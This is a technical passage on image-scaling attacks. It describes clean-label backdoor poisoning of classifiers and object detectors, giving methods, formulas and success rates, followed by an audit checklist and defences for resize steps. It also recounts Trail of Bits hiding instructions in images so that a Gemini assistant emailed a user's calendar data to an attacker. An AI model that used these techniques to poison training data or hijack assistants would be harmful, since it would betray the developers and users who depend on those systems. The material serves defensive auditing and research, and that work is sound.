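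In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on photographs of 60 public figures. They put a blue square on pictures of 59 people and hid these pictures in photographs of the remaining person. In this test, their method hid up to three pictures in one file, each for a different common input size (96, 112 or 224 pixels), so the attacker does not have to guess which size the victim will choose.

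In ResNet18, a small version of ResNet, the backdoor worked on 100% of test images at all three sizes, the same as a backdoor with visible triggers and changed labels. At 224 pixels, the model's accuracy on clean images was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% without poisoning. The same files also implanted the backdoor in VGG16. With 30 poisoned files out of 4,921 training images, or 0.61%, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time.

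Although that percentage is small, an attacker would have to supply most of the pictures of one person, because the dataset held only 90 photographs of the target and the main experiment used 59 of them as disguises. It is also unclear how well the disguise works. The poisoned files were 448 by 448 pixels, so shrinking them to 224 gives a ratio of only 2. At that ratio, nearest-neighbour scaling uses a quarter of the pixels, and bilinear scaling can use all of them. Wang and colleagues describe the traces as almost imperceptible, but they judged similarity with image-comparison measures and their own examples. They found that hiding more pictures in one file made it look less like the source, though using a larger file partly offset this.

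Reif kept the labels correct while modifying only part of each poisoned image. The attacker hides a green rectangle in images that already belong to the target class and leaves all other images unchanged. The model can recognise these images by the sign itself, but the rectangle is an additional clue. If enough images contain the rectangle, the model starts to rely on it and predicts the target class when the rectangle appears on other signs.

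| Share of the target class with the trigger | Trigger success | Accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.85% | 96.47% |
| 10% | 79.26% | 96.50% |
| 30% | 93.46% | 95.66% |
| 50% | 99.81% | 97.03% |

The percentages refer to one class, not the whole dataset. If the target was again the 100 km/h sign, which made up 3.3% of the training data, 30% of the class is about 1% of all images. A reviewer who compares images with labels would find no mismatches.

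### A test on photographs with several objects

*TransCAB* (2022), which attacked object detectors, came closest to a test on ordinary photographs. A detector draws a labelled box around each object in a picture, so a reviewer has to check the boxes as well as the labels. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, meant to make the wearer invisible to the detector.

The researchers photographed people in the T-shirt, then used an editing tool to erase the wearer from a copy of each photograph. They used the edited copy as the source image and a smaller version of the original as the target. They drew correct boxes around everything in the edited copy. When the training program shrank the resulting image, the person in the T-shirt reappeared without a box. Training treats anything without a box as background, so the detector learned to ignore people in that shirt.

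The researchers poisoned 20 of 14,041 training images, or 0.14%, and tested the detectors on 16 videos with 10,798 frames of indoor and outdoor scenes. The attack's success rate varied with the choice of poisoned images. Among ten randomly chosen sets, one produced a rate of 94.26% on the YOLOv4 detector and another only 58.99%. Sets with mostly front-facing people and an even mix of scenes produced rates between 89.95% and 94.26%. The poisoned images that worked on YOLOv4 reached 86.41% on the related YOLOv3 but only 36.08% on CenterNet, which has a different design. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the rate on CenterNet rose to 98.34%.

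The labels stayed meaningful only with the matching background. When the researchers used unrelated photographs as sources, the boxes no longer fitted the hidden pictures. The detector then also missed other people and objects near the T-shirt, which an operator would be more likely to notice. In a separate attack meant to make the detector label the wearer as a dining table, unrelated photographs reduced success to almost zero.

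How well the disguise worked depended on the ratio, as in the earlier examples. At a ratio of 3, the researchers could see faint traces of the hidden person on close inspection, and at 5 the traces were harder to see.

### How far the results carry

The 2020 experiment used small pictures enlarged eightfold, one plain trigger and one network. Enlarged pictures are smoother than real photographs of the same size, because enlarging adds pixels but no detail. Isolated dots may therefore be easier to see in them than in a detailed photograph, so the experiment could understate how well the attack hides. But the setup also favoured the attacker, who knew the exact resize settings and had a convenient scaling ratio.

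Later studies reduce some of these doubts. They test several networks on faces, road signs and everyday scenes, with triggers ranging from a coloured square to a T-shirt. But most still used enlarged pictures. Reif enlarged the traffic signs to 800 pixels, and Wang and colleagues used 448-pixel files although the pictures in their datasets were mostly smaller. Little of this testing has used large photographs straight from a camera, which a real image pipeline would receive.

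Scaling attacks do not depend on the network, so a hidden trigger should work as well on a newer network if the resize step produces the intended pixels. Whether it does is uncertain. Trail of Bits notes that fixed input sizes are less common in newer systems than in the older ones that researchers attacked with scaling backdoors, though the software around a model may still shrink images.

Published work on vision-language models, which process images and text together, has studied backdoors and image-scaling attacks separately. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) implanted BadNets-style triggers in such models by poisoning 5% of the data used to adapt them. The backdoor worked even with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. The triggers were not hidden by scaling.

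Work on scaling has instead concentrated on models that are already trained. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) describes a program that adjusts each image according to the model's responses, and reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without such adjustment. This attack and those by Trail of Bits and by Zhao and colleagues hid instructions for the model to follow, and none of them altered training data. No published experiment appears to have trained a vision-language model on triggers hidden by image scaling. The separate results make such an attack plausible where the training program shrinks images with a vulnerable method, but its success rate is unknown.

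## Poisoned images whose labels look right

A reviewer compares the label with the full-size image, but the model trains on the resized image with the same label. If the two images differ, the label can match the one the reviewer sees but not the one used in training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, uses the term dirty-label for attacks that give poisoned images a false label, in contrast to clean-label attacks. A file that hides a whole picture is clean-label at full size and dirty-label after resizing.

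With image scaling, the attacker does not have to search for poison using the victim's network, as Poison Frogs and most other clean-label methods require. Wang and colleagues point out that poison made with such a search can fail if the victim picks another architecture or trains the network from scratch. Gao and colleagues add that the attacker does not need to control the labelling. An honest annotator looks at the full-size file and gives it the label the attacker wants.

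### Blending in a faint copy

The overlay attack that Quiring and Rieck adapted from Poison Frogs is the mildest case, because even the resized image still shows mostly what the label says. With Z for the dog photograph that the model should misread and X for a cat picture, the blended picture is:

X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X

The number α is the opacity of the copy. Suppose a cat pixel has the value 200 and the matching pixel of Z has the value 80. With α = 0.3, the blended pixel is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 200 = 164. At a scaling ratio of 8, the attack lowers one pixel in a block of 64 from 200 to 164 and leaves the other 63 unchanged. Each sampled pixel changes by α · (Z − X), which is at most 76.5 levels at this opacity.

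Quiring and Rieck tested the attack on 50 random pairs of classes, using the same enlarged pictures as in their backdoor experiment. For each pair they picked a random Z, set α to 0.3 and varied the number of altered training images. They also ran every test with the overlay left visible. The attack succeeded more often as the number of altered images grew, in line with Shafahi and colleagues' results. Hiding the overlay reduced the success rate only slightly.

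The black square in the backdoor experiment worked just as well when hidden. Quiring and Rieck do not explain the difference, but it may be partly because their tolerance of one level is a larger share of a faint overlay than of a strong trigger.

The overlay was also harder to see. The black square left unusual noise in one corner, but Quiring and Rieck could not notice the hidden dog even on closer inspection. They conclude that scaling helps a poisoning attack most when the change is weak and spread over a large area. A calculation for plain pictures, with the pixel values above and a file of 256 by 256 pixels, shows why:

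| Hidden change | Edited pixels | Change per pixel | PSNR, whole file | PSNR, worst 32 by 32 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 16 | 200 levels | 38.2 dB | 20.2 dB |
| Overlay, α = 0.3 | 1,024 | 36 levels | 35.1 dB | 35.1 dB |
| Overlay, α = 0.5 | 1,024 | 60 levels | 30.6 dB | 30.6 dB |

The black square changes the image less in total than the overlay does. But a viewer notices the most altered spot, and the overlay's most altered spot is far closer to the original.

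The last row suggests that an attacker who hides the overlay could also make it more opaque. Shafahi and colleagues found a 50% overlay noticeable when it was not hidden, but a hidden one would still match the source well by this measure. Quiring and Rieck tested only 30%, so it is unknown how much the extra opacity would help.

The experiment also does not show whether the model would also misread a second photograph of the same dog.

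### Replacing the whole picture

In the face-recognition example from *Decamouflage*, photographs of an administrator hide pictures of Alice and Bob in black-framed glasses. The model learns to associate the glasses with the label "administrator" because ordinary photographs of Alice still carry her name, so her face alone doesn't predict that label. Hiding pictures of many different people strengthens the effect, since the glasses are then the only thing those pictures share.

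This example is an illustration. The experiments listed in *Decamouflage* measure how well its detectors find attack images, not whether a model trained on such images would classify a stranger wearing the glasses as the administrator.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest real test, which used the 60 public figures and blue square described earlier. They repeated it on STL and part of Tiny-ImageNet, two ten-class collections of everyday objects and animals, and the trigger again worked on 100% of test images. Each result is an average over ten runs. In every case they adapted networks that other developers had already trained on ImageNet, so a network trained from scratch might need a different number of poisoned files.

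Their method can hide several pictures in one file because it drops the fixed tolerance that Xiao and colleagues used. With T₁ to Tₖ for the hidden pictures, it solves:

minimise ‖Δ‖ + ‖scale₁(S + Δ) − T₁‖ + … + ‖scaleₖ(S + Δ) − Tₖ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. The program balances the visible change against the errors in all the hidden pictures, so a hidden picture may come out somewhat distorted. Wang and colleagues accept this because reviewers look at the full-size file, and the model only has to learn the trigger from the distorted picture. Solving each colour channel as a whole, rather than row by row, also cut the time needed to hide one picture of 114 by 114 pixels in a file of 448 by 448 from 1,893 seconds to 67.

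The label on such a file is correct, but the image may not look clean. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the files matched their sources when they hid pictures 64, 96 and 114 pixels wide:

| Source image | File size | One hidden picture | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 448 × 448 | 27.5 dB | 22.1 dB | 19.4 dB |
| Face | 1,024 × 1,024 | 34.4 dB | 29.3 dB | 26.4 dB |
| Animal | 448 × 448 | 25.3 dB | 19.8 dB | 17.1 dB |
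| Animal | 1,024 × 1,024 | 32.1 dB | 27.0 dB | 24.1 dB |

In the smaller files, hiding two or three pictures lowers the match below 25 dB, the level Quiring and colleagues consider strong. The files in the backdoor tests were also 448 pixels wide but hid larger pictures, at 96, 112 and 224 pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling, those three sizes together can use up to 36% of the file's pixels, compared with 13% for the sizes in the table. The poisoned files in the backdoor tests were therefore probably noisier than those in the table. They would pass a check that only compares names with faces, but someone who looks at image quality might reject them.

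The attacker also has to match the resize method. When Wang and colleagues prepared a file for nearest-neighbour scaling but shrank it with Lanczos, the result looked like the source image. In all their experiments, the hidden picture appeared only when they shrank the file with the method it was prepared for.

Replacement can also produce a backdoor that works for only one person. Wang and colleagues hid 50 pictures of one person wearing sunglasses in photographs of the target. They also added "cover" images, unaltered photographs of other people in sunglasses, labeled with their correct names. With 10 cover images, the model identified the chosen person in sunglasses as the target 97.2% of the time, but did so for other wearers only 1.7% of the time. With 50 cover images, the rates fell to 75.8% and 0.6%. A tester who tried the same sunglasses on a few colleagues would most likely miss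 the backdoor.

### Object detectors: boxes as well as labels

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) explain both forms of the blue T-shirt attack in *MACAB*, an earlier version of the *TransCAB* study. To make the wearer invisible to the detector, the attacker erases the person from the source image or takes a second photograph after the person has left. To make the detector report a dining table instead, the attacker puts a table where the wearer stood, with a correct box labelled "diningtable". After the image is resized, that box surrounds the person in the T-shirt.

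This attack uses scaling only to get the pictures past the reviewer. After the resize, the detector trains on essentially the same data it would get if someone had deleted the wearer's box from an ordinary photograph or changed its class. Once the detector is in use, the attacker needs no scaling and simply walks past the camera in the T-shirt, which cost about $3.50 online. The shirt came in four colours, and the researchers designed the attack so that only the blue one works.

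Ma and colleagues counted an invisibility attack as failed in a frame if the detector drew a "person" box that overlapped the box marking the wearer's true position by more than half (the area shared by the two boxes divided by their combined area). Success rates differed widely between scenes. In one experiment on YOLOv4, the mean was 89.95%, but the rate was 51.93% in one video and 100% in two others. Ma and colleagues claim success above 90% in the paper's summary, but the rate on CenterNet was far lower with the same number of poisoned images.

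Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, resisted the invisibility attack. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and training uses only a random sample of the background regions. A wearer without a box is one background region among many, so training rarely uses it, even when about 3% of the images are poisoned. The dining-table attack gives the wearer a box, which training does use, and Faster R-CNN was more vulnerable to this attack than the one-stage detectors were. In a few frames, it detected both a person and a table in the same place.

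Making each file took only about 30 minutes on a personal computer, or about ten hours for all 20. YOLOv4 has three common input sizes. If the attacker does not know which one the victim will use, Ma and colleagues suggest preparing a separate set for each, about 60 files in total.

It is less clear how much variation in the training program the attack can tolerate. The researchers trained with the usual random variations, including flips, colour changes and changes of scale and aspect ratio. But they also found that resizing a file to a different aspect ratio before resizing it to the input size destroyed the hidden picture. At least some of the poisoned files must therefore have gone through the expected resize without being rescaled first. Random scaling could block the attack or leave it untouched, depending on whether it happens before or after that resize, so anyone assessing a training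 program should check the order.

### How the three attacks compare

| | Blending | Replacement | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size file | A clean cat, labelled "cat" | The administrator, correctly named | A scene with correct boxes |
| Resized image | The cat with a faint dog | Another person with the trigger | The same scene with the T-shirt wearer, who has no box or a wrong class |
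| What the model learns | To call one dog photograph a cat | To link the trigger to the administrator | To miss or misname anyone in the T-shirt |
| Altered images in a published test | About 50 | 30 of 4,921 | 20 of 14,041 |
| Success in that test | About 60% | 95.4% | About 90% to 94% (YOLOv4) |

The figure for blending comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who left the overlay visible and also ran a search through the network. The attacks can't be ranked by these numbers because the tasks, networks and training methods all differ, but the numbers show that an attacker may need only a few dozen files. A reviewer who opened 100 random images from the detector's training set would have about a 13% chance of seeing any of the 20 poisoned ones.

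Checking resized images instead of full-size files would make some of these attacks easier to spot than others. Replacement becomes obvious because the face no longer matches the name. In the detector attack, a reviewer could mistake a missing box around a person for an annotator's oversight, but not a person labelled as a table. Blending is the hardest to spot because the label still fits the picture and the overlay is faint. The reviewer also has to use the same resize method and output size as the training program, or the hidden picture may not appear.

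Counting the images in each class can help detect poisoning. Wang and colleagues note that a high poisoning rate makes the target class noticeably large, which could arouse suspicion even when every label is correct. An insider could avoid this by altering pictures already in the dataset instead of adding new ones.

### Clean-label backdoors without hidden pictures

Newer methods reduce the advantage that scaling gives an attacker. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), many effective clean-label backdoors require the attacker to train a model or run a long optimisation, and the simpler ones work poorly when only a few images carry the trigger. *Checkerboard* instead computes its trigger from a fixed formula, without using the training data or a substitute model. It reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks that limit how far the trigger may change the image.

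For object detectors, *DETOUR* (2026) uses pictures of a mug from several angles as the trigger, so the backdoor responds to the mug at different sizes and orientations and anywhere in the image. A reviewer has little reason to suspect an everyday object, even if the attacker doesn't hide it. A safe resize step can keep a hidden picture from reaching the model, but it doesn't generally protect against triggers present in the full-size image.

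## Checking whether a resize step is exposed

A resize step is exposed when an attacker can set its output by editing a small share of the pixels in the original image. An auditor can check this without the trained model, because exposure depends only on the resize software, its settings and the image sizes.

### The check in order

1. Find every resize between the stored file and the model.
2. For each one, note the library and its version, the method, any smoothing option (usually named "antialias") and the output size.
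3. Divide the width and height of real images by the output size. This gives the scaling ratio β in each direction.
4. Compare the kernel width σ with β. If σ is smaller, the step ignores some pixels and is exposed.

The first step is easy to get wrong because images may be shrunk before the training program opens them. PyPI's *img2dataset* page describes a tool that downloads images from lists of web addresses. By default, it resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, adding a border where needed, and saves it as a JPEG. Tools that pack a dataset for training can also shrink images. An example in FFCV's *Working with images* shrinks anything above 256 pixels and compresses some images at JPEG quality 50.

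After such a step, the ratio calculated from the stored files is misleading. If the downloader shrinks a 1,792-pixel photograph to 256 pixels, the ratio is 7. The training program then shrinks 256 pixels to 224, a ratio of only 1.14, which looks harmless. The auditor needs the original sizes, which are in the metadata img2dataset saves with each image.

Training and prediction often use different resize steps, so each should be checked separately. In PyTorch, a single output size sets only the shorter side, so a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels resized to 232 becomes 309 by 232, a ratio of about 12.9 in both directions. If outsiders supply the files, they choose the input size, so the auditor should calculate β for the largest file the pipeline accepts.

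The comparison in step 4 can also pass a resize step that is exposed. At odd whole-number ratios, OpenCV's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods all behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. At a ratio of 7, for example, Lanczos reads only one pixel in 49, but it passes the comparison because its kernel is 8 pixels wide. At these ratios, the auditor should count the kernel width as 1.

Unequal weights cause a similar problem. Quiring and colleagues note that an ideal method would give every pixel under the kernel the same weight, whereas most kernels give little weight to pixels near the edge. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's bicubic kernel covers all four pixels along each axis, but the middle two have weights of about 0.59 each and the outer two about −0.09. An attacker could concentrate on the middle two along each axis, which make up a quarter of the image's pixels. The auditor should treat the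 step as doubtful if a fixed kernel is only just as wide as β.

### Kernel widths in 2020

In their 2020 study, Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and recorded the kernel width of each method:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | Not available | 6β |
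| Area | β | β | β |

Most OpenCV and TensorFlow kernels had a fixed width, so shrinking a large image left unused pixels between them. Pillow widened its kernels as the downscaling ratio grew. At a ratio of 8, its bilinear kernel covered 16 pixels along each axis and its bicubic kernel covered 32. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default, but PyTorch resized images with Pillow, which gave its users protection that Caffe and TensorFlow users lacked.

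Nearest-neighbour scaling has a width of 1 in every library because it copies a single pixel by definition. It was the default in Pillow 6.0 for programs that called Pillow directly. An old program that doesn't name a method may therefore be exposed even though it uses Pillow.

These widths apply to the versions in the table. A library can change how a method works without renaming it, as Pillow did when version 2.7.0 changed almost all of its resize filters.

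### Current defaults

The table below comes from the official documentation for PyTorch's image library torchvision (*Resize*), TensorFlow (as of July 2024), Keras (*Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*), OpenCV (*Geometric Image Transformations*), and img2dataset.

| Software | Default method | Smoothing when shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| torchvision 0.17 and later | Bilinear | On |
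| torchvision before 0.17 | Bilinear | On for Pillow images, off for tensors |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear | Off |
| Keras 3 | Bilinear | Off |
| OpenCV | Bilinear | No such option |
| img2dataset | Area | Part of the method |

Before version 0.17, the same line of torchvision code could be safe for an image opened with Pillow but exposed for the same image converted to a tensor, the numerical array that PyTorch uses for calculations. A developer can still switch smoothing off for tensors, so the auditor should check that setting as well as the version. The setting has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling.

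The vision models in Hugging Face's Transformers library come with image processors that prepare pictures for each model. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, these use torchvision by default and can run on a graphics processor. They can therefore resize tensors, for which smoothing is optional, so the auditor should check which smoothing setting the model's processor passes to torchvision.

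In TensorFlow, the kernel widens with the scaling ratio when smoothing is on, and area scaling always smooths. The documentation also suggests that the sampling positions have changed since 2020. In one example, TensorFlow shrinks five rows to three, and the first new row is two-thirds of the first old row plus one-third of the second. The formula in the 2020 study would have copied the first row. The new result matches OpenCV's formula, in which bilinear scaling gives the same result as nearest-neighbour scaling only at odd whole-number ratios.

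If that holds generally, TensorFlow's bilinear method now reads 6.25% of the pixels at a ratio of 8, up from 1.6%. This would make a trigger like the one in Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment harder to hide at that ratio. The resize step would still be exposed, and an attacker who can choose the file size could use a ratio of 7 or 9 instead.

OpenCV recommends area scaling for shrinking because it generally looks best, but programmers have to select it explicitly. Albumentations (2025), a library that creates altered copies of training images, resizes with OpenCV unless the user sets an environment variable to select Pillow or another library. Whether the same training code is exposed can therefore depend on the computer it runs on.

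Pillow's *Concepts* confirms that the resize function still uses every pixel that may contribute to the result when the filter is bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos. For other transformations, the bilinear filter uses only 2 by 2 pixels and the bicubic filter 4 by 4, so a program that shrinks an image that way loses the protection against scaling attacks.

The default in img2dataset is safe, but a user can select another shrinking method or turn resizing off. With resizing off, the training program receives the full-size files, and whether they are exposed to the attack depends on how that program resizes them.

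### One audit, two verdicts

Suppose a company trains a network on square photographs 1,792 pixels wide, and the network takes images 224 pixels wide. One team resizes the photographs with OpenCV's default method, and another uses Pillow's bilinear method. Both teams reduce the width by a factor of 1,792 / 224 = 8.

| | OpenCV, default | Pillow, bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel width σ | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
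| Comparison with β = 8 | Narrower | Wider |
| Pixels that affect the result | 200,704 of 3,211,264 (6.25%) | All |
| Verdict | Exposed | Not exposed |

Both methods are called "bilinear", so a record that gives only the method name would miss the difference. The OpenCV figure also assumes that every file is 1,792 pixels wide. If the pipeline accepts other sizes, an attacker can submit a file 1,568 pixels wide. The ratio is then 7, and OpenCV reads only 2% of the pixels.

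The auditor can confirm the verdict with eight test images, each black with a white vertical line every eight pixels. The lines start at column 1 in the first image, column 2 in the second, and so on. The auditor saves the images in a lossless format such as PNG, runs them through the actual pipeline and looks at the resized versions. The kernel weights predict these results, apart from small differences at the edges:

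| Resize step | Eight resized images |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | One white, seven black |
| OpenCV, bilinear | Two mid-grey (about 128), six black |
| Pillow bilinear, or area | All the same dark grey (about 32) |

A black result means the step used none of the white lines in that image. Horizontal lines test the other direction. If the results don't match the documented settings, the pipeline may contain a resize the auditor has missed.

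### What 36 viewers noticed

An exposed step is most useful to an attacker when people fail to notice the manipulation. Quiring and colleagues tested this with 36 participants from different professions. The researchers hid ImageNet photographs inside others at scaling ratios between 2 and 10. Participants saw three attack images for each of five ranges of ratios and marked which of three classes they could see: the source, the hidden image or an unrelated class. An attack counted as successful if a participant marked only the source.

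With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants failed to notice most attack images once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden picture. PSNR measurements on the full set of images showed the same trend.

After Pillow's bilinear scaling, the network still recognised the hidden picture in 87% of cases. The other attempts failed because the solver found no solution for those pairs of images. But the attacker had to change so much of the file that people could see the hidden picture in the full-size image.

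Pillow's kernels overlap, so each source pixel contributes to several output pixels, and editing it to change one output pixel also changes that pixel's neighbours. If an attacker wants to darken the whole resized image by 100 levels at a ratio of 8, OpenCV's bilinear method requires changing only 4 of every 64 source pixels by 100 levels, which gives a PSNR of 20.2 dB. With Pillow's bilinear method, the smallest possible change darkens every source pixel by 100 levels. This lowers the PSNR to 8.1 dB, below the 15 dB minimum for a successful attack.

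Quiring and colleagues also tried an attack on Pillow that could change two pixels freely and all others by at most 10 levels. On 120 pairs of images with scaling ratios between 4 and 5, it never succeeded against bilinear scaling. It succeeded once against bicubic scaling, but that file showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

The viewer study used whole hidden photographs, so a ratio of 5 is not a safe limit for small triggers. Someone asked to name the objects in a picture might not report a patch of noise in one corner, even at a lower ratio. The participants also knew that an image might contain more than one class, so they may have looked more carefully than a hurried annotator would. The auditor should therefore treat the step as exposed at any ratio if σ is smaller than β.

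### What can disturb an attack

Other processing can spoil an attack image by moving or altering the pixels that the attacker edited. Researchers have tested only some of these effects:

| Change | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Different scaling method | The hidden picture does not appear | Tested by Wang and colleagues |
| Resize to another aspect ratio first | The hidden picture is lost | Tested by Ma and colleagues |
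| Crop before the resize | Usually breaks the attack | Inference |
| JPEG compression | Depends on the quality setting | Inference and calculation |
| Earlier resize | Depends on the earlier method | Inference |
| Different input size | Breaks files made for the old size | Inference |

Cropping before the resize shifts the grid of sampled pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 8, the attacker's edits are eight pixels apart in each direction. If a crop keeps this ratio but starts at a random position, the samples line up with the edits in one of 64 cases. A random resized crop, common in training, resizes a region of random size, which usually changes the ratio too. About one output pixel in 64 would then come from an edited pixel, producing scattered specks instead of the hidden picture.

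A random crop in training doesn't protect the finished system if prediction uses a fixed resize. Cropping after the resize also offers little protection because the hidden picture has already appeared by then, though the crop can cut off part of a trigger near the edge.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail. At a ratio of 8, nearest-neighbour scaling samples one pixel per block. If an attacker darkens that pixel from 200 to 40 in an otherwise plain grey block, saving at quality 95 changes the edited pixel by only a few levels, according to a calculation with JPEG's standard brightness table. At quality 50, the pixel rises to about 110, so the edit loses almost half its strength. A strong trigger might still survive this weakening, and no test has established a quality setting that reliably stops the attack.

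By default, img2dataset compresses images at quality 95, so compression alone would probably leave most of an attack intact. The tool's area scaling protects much better. When it shrinks a 1,792-pixel image to 256 pixels, each output pixel is the average of 49 source pixels. Changing one of those source pixels by 160 levels shifts the average by about 3 levels, which is too little to form a convincing hidden picture in the next resize.

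The order of the steps matters because a safe method in the second step cannot bring back the original picture once the first step has replaced it. If the downloader used nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker could prepare files in which a hidden picture appears at its 256-pixel output size. That picture would still be recognisable after the later reduction to 224 pixels.

Changing the input size affects existing attack images in the same way as moving the grid. A file prepared for 224 pixels should fail if the company switches to 256, but an attacker who learns the new size can prepare another. Wang and colleagues' method can also target several sizes with one file. An auditor should therefore not clear an exposed step just because other processing might disturb an attack.

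### Exposure in deployed systems

In 2025, Trail of Bits attacked commercial AI assistants through exposed resize steps. It hid instructions in images that people submit to a finished system rather than poisoning training data, so the attacks don't show that anyone could plant a backdoor in these products.

The attacks also worked on Gemini's web interface, its API when accessed through a command-line tool, and the AI service Genspark. The most serious demonstration used Gemini's own command-line tool with Zapier, a service that connects an assistant to other applications. By default, this connection approved every action automatically. When a user uploaded an image that looked harmless, its hidden text made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

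The command-line tool gave the user no preview of the resized image. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. A user who checked the image on screen would therefore miss anything that appeared only after resizing, as would a reviewer who inspects only the full-size files in a dataset.

To find out how each product resized images, Trail of Bits submitted test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. The blurring, false patterns and colour errors in the results usually revealed both the scaling method and the library. The company also released Anamorpher, an open-source program that creates attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. For bicubic scaling, Anamorpher edits pixels in dark parts of a picture, choosing those with the most weight in the resized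 result. When the image shrinks, the dark background turns red and black text stands out against it.

Trail of Bits describes successful demonstrations in its post but doesn't say how often the hidden text works. The company also found the weakness in products it didn't name, and expects it to matter even more on phones and other small devices, where fixed image sizes are more common.

The company also warns against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method, partly because attacks are not limited to the three methods that Anamorpher supports. This doesn't contradict the 2020 results for Pillow, which concern a different question. Comparing σ with β shows whether an attacker can control the output through a few sampled pixels, whatever the method is called. If the kernel is wide enough, an auditor can rule out that kind of control for the settings and image sizes checked, but not pictures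 like those of Zhao and colleagues, which don't depend on it.

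## Making the resize step safe

Developers can repair a vulnerable resize step by switching to a scaling method that gives weight to every source pixel. If they have to keep the existing method, they can instead rebuild the sampled pixels from neighbouring pixels before shrinking the image. Quiring and colleagues proposed and tested both repairs in their 2020 study.

### Averaging every pixel

Area scaling replaces each block of pixels with its plain average, so no small group of pixels can control the result.

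Suppose software shrinks a 4 by 4 block of pixels to a single pixel. Every pixel in the block has the value 200, and the attacker wants the model to receive 40.

- With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker changes the one sampled pixel from 200 to 40 and leaves the other 15 alone.
- With area scaling, the average has to fall by 160. Setting one pixel to 0 lowers it by 200 / 16 = 12.5, and 160 / 12.5 = 12.8. The attacker therefore has to change 13 of the 16 pixels, 12 of them to 0 and one to 40.

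The attacker could also darken all 16 pixels by 160 levels. Either way, the full-size file shows a dark patch in a light area.

The attacker's effort depends on how far the target value is from the source value. A black trigger needs an average of 0, so all 16 pixels have to turn black, and the trigger is as visible in the full-size file as in the resized image the model receives. A 30% overlay that lowers the value from 200 to 164 needs a drop of only 36 levels in each pixel, which is the same as laying the faint picture over the full-size image, as in the original overlay attack. Area scaling stops an attacker from using the resize step to hide a trigger, but it does not stop an overlay that is faint enough to go unnoticed in the full-size image.

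### Attacks designed for area scaling

The method of Xiao and colleagues works on rows and columns, so it does not apply to area scaling, which averages rectangular blocks. Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks on area scaling for an adaptive attacker. One spreads the change evenly over each block, and the other changes as few pixels as possible.

Both attacks made the model recognise the hidden picture every time, but neither hid it from people. The mean PSNR was 8.6 dB when the attack spread the change and 6.7 dB when it changed few pixels, both far below the 15 dB under which the study counted an attack as failed. These values correspond to typical differences of about 95 and 118 grey levels per pixel, compared with about 14 for a strong match of 25 dB.

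The attack meant to change few pixels still altered about half of them in most images. In a few images it needed to change only 28%, but the source image was no longer recognisable even in the five best examples.

The researchers then made the task easier by searching for the source image that best suited each target. On the 100 best pairs, the mean PSNR rose to 16 dB for the even change and 12 dB for the other attack. The 16 dB mean is just above the study's limit for failure, but the hidden picture was still visible in every image.

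The hidden image in all these tests was a whole photograph, so they did not cover small triggers or faint overlays. The worked block above is the better guide for those.

### What averaging costs

Area scaling reads every pixel, so it takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling. Its equal weights can also blur detail useful to the model. Traces of an attack remain because the manipulated pixels still count towards the average. In the study, these traces were too weak to produce the attacker's class, but the network did not always return the correct class.

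A more practical objection is that a new scaling method changes the input of a model that is already trained. *Decamouflage* criticises the repairs for poor compatibility with existing scaling methods. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) mentions changes to software libraries, lower accuracy and even retraining as possible drawbacks. The owner should therefore compare accuracy on clean images before and after the switch. The objection matters little when the owner is about to train the model anyway, since training can use the new method from the start.

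### Rebuilding the sampled pixels

The alternative is a filter that runs just before the existing resize step:

1. From the scaling method and the output size, work out which source pixels the resize will sample.
2. Around each sampled pixel, take a window twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio.
3. Leave out the sampled pixel itself and any other sampled pixels in the window.
4. Replace the sampled pixel with the median of the remaining pixels, which is the middle value when they are in order. The random filter takes one of them at random instead.
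5. Resize the image as before.

At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the window has 8 by 8 pixels. Four of these are sampled pixels, so the filter takes the median of the other 60. If the attacker sets a sampled pixel to 40 in a plain area of value 200, those 60 neighbours are still 200, and the filter restores the pixel to 200. To force a median of 40, the attacker would also have to change 31 of the 60 neighbours.

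The filter needs unsampled neighbouring pixels, but a bilinear kernel at a scaling ratio of 2 can sample every pixel. A developer should therefore check how an implementation handles low ratios.

Quiring and colleagues tested the filters on attack images that had succeeded against an unprotected resize step. With either filter in place, none of them produced the attacker's class. The table shows how often the network gave the filtered attack images the same prediction as the original picture, and how often unmodified images kept their predictions after filtering.

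| Scaling method | Median filter, attack images | Median filter, unmodified | Random filter, attack images | Random filter, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 99.6–100% | 99.0–99.6% | 88.1–89.3% | 89.1–90.4% |
| Bilinear | 100% | 98.9–99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
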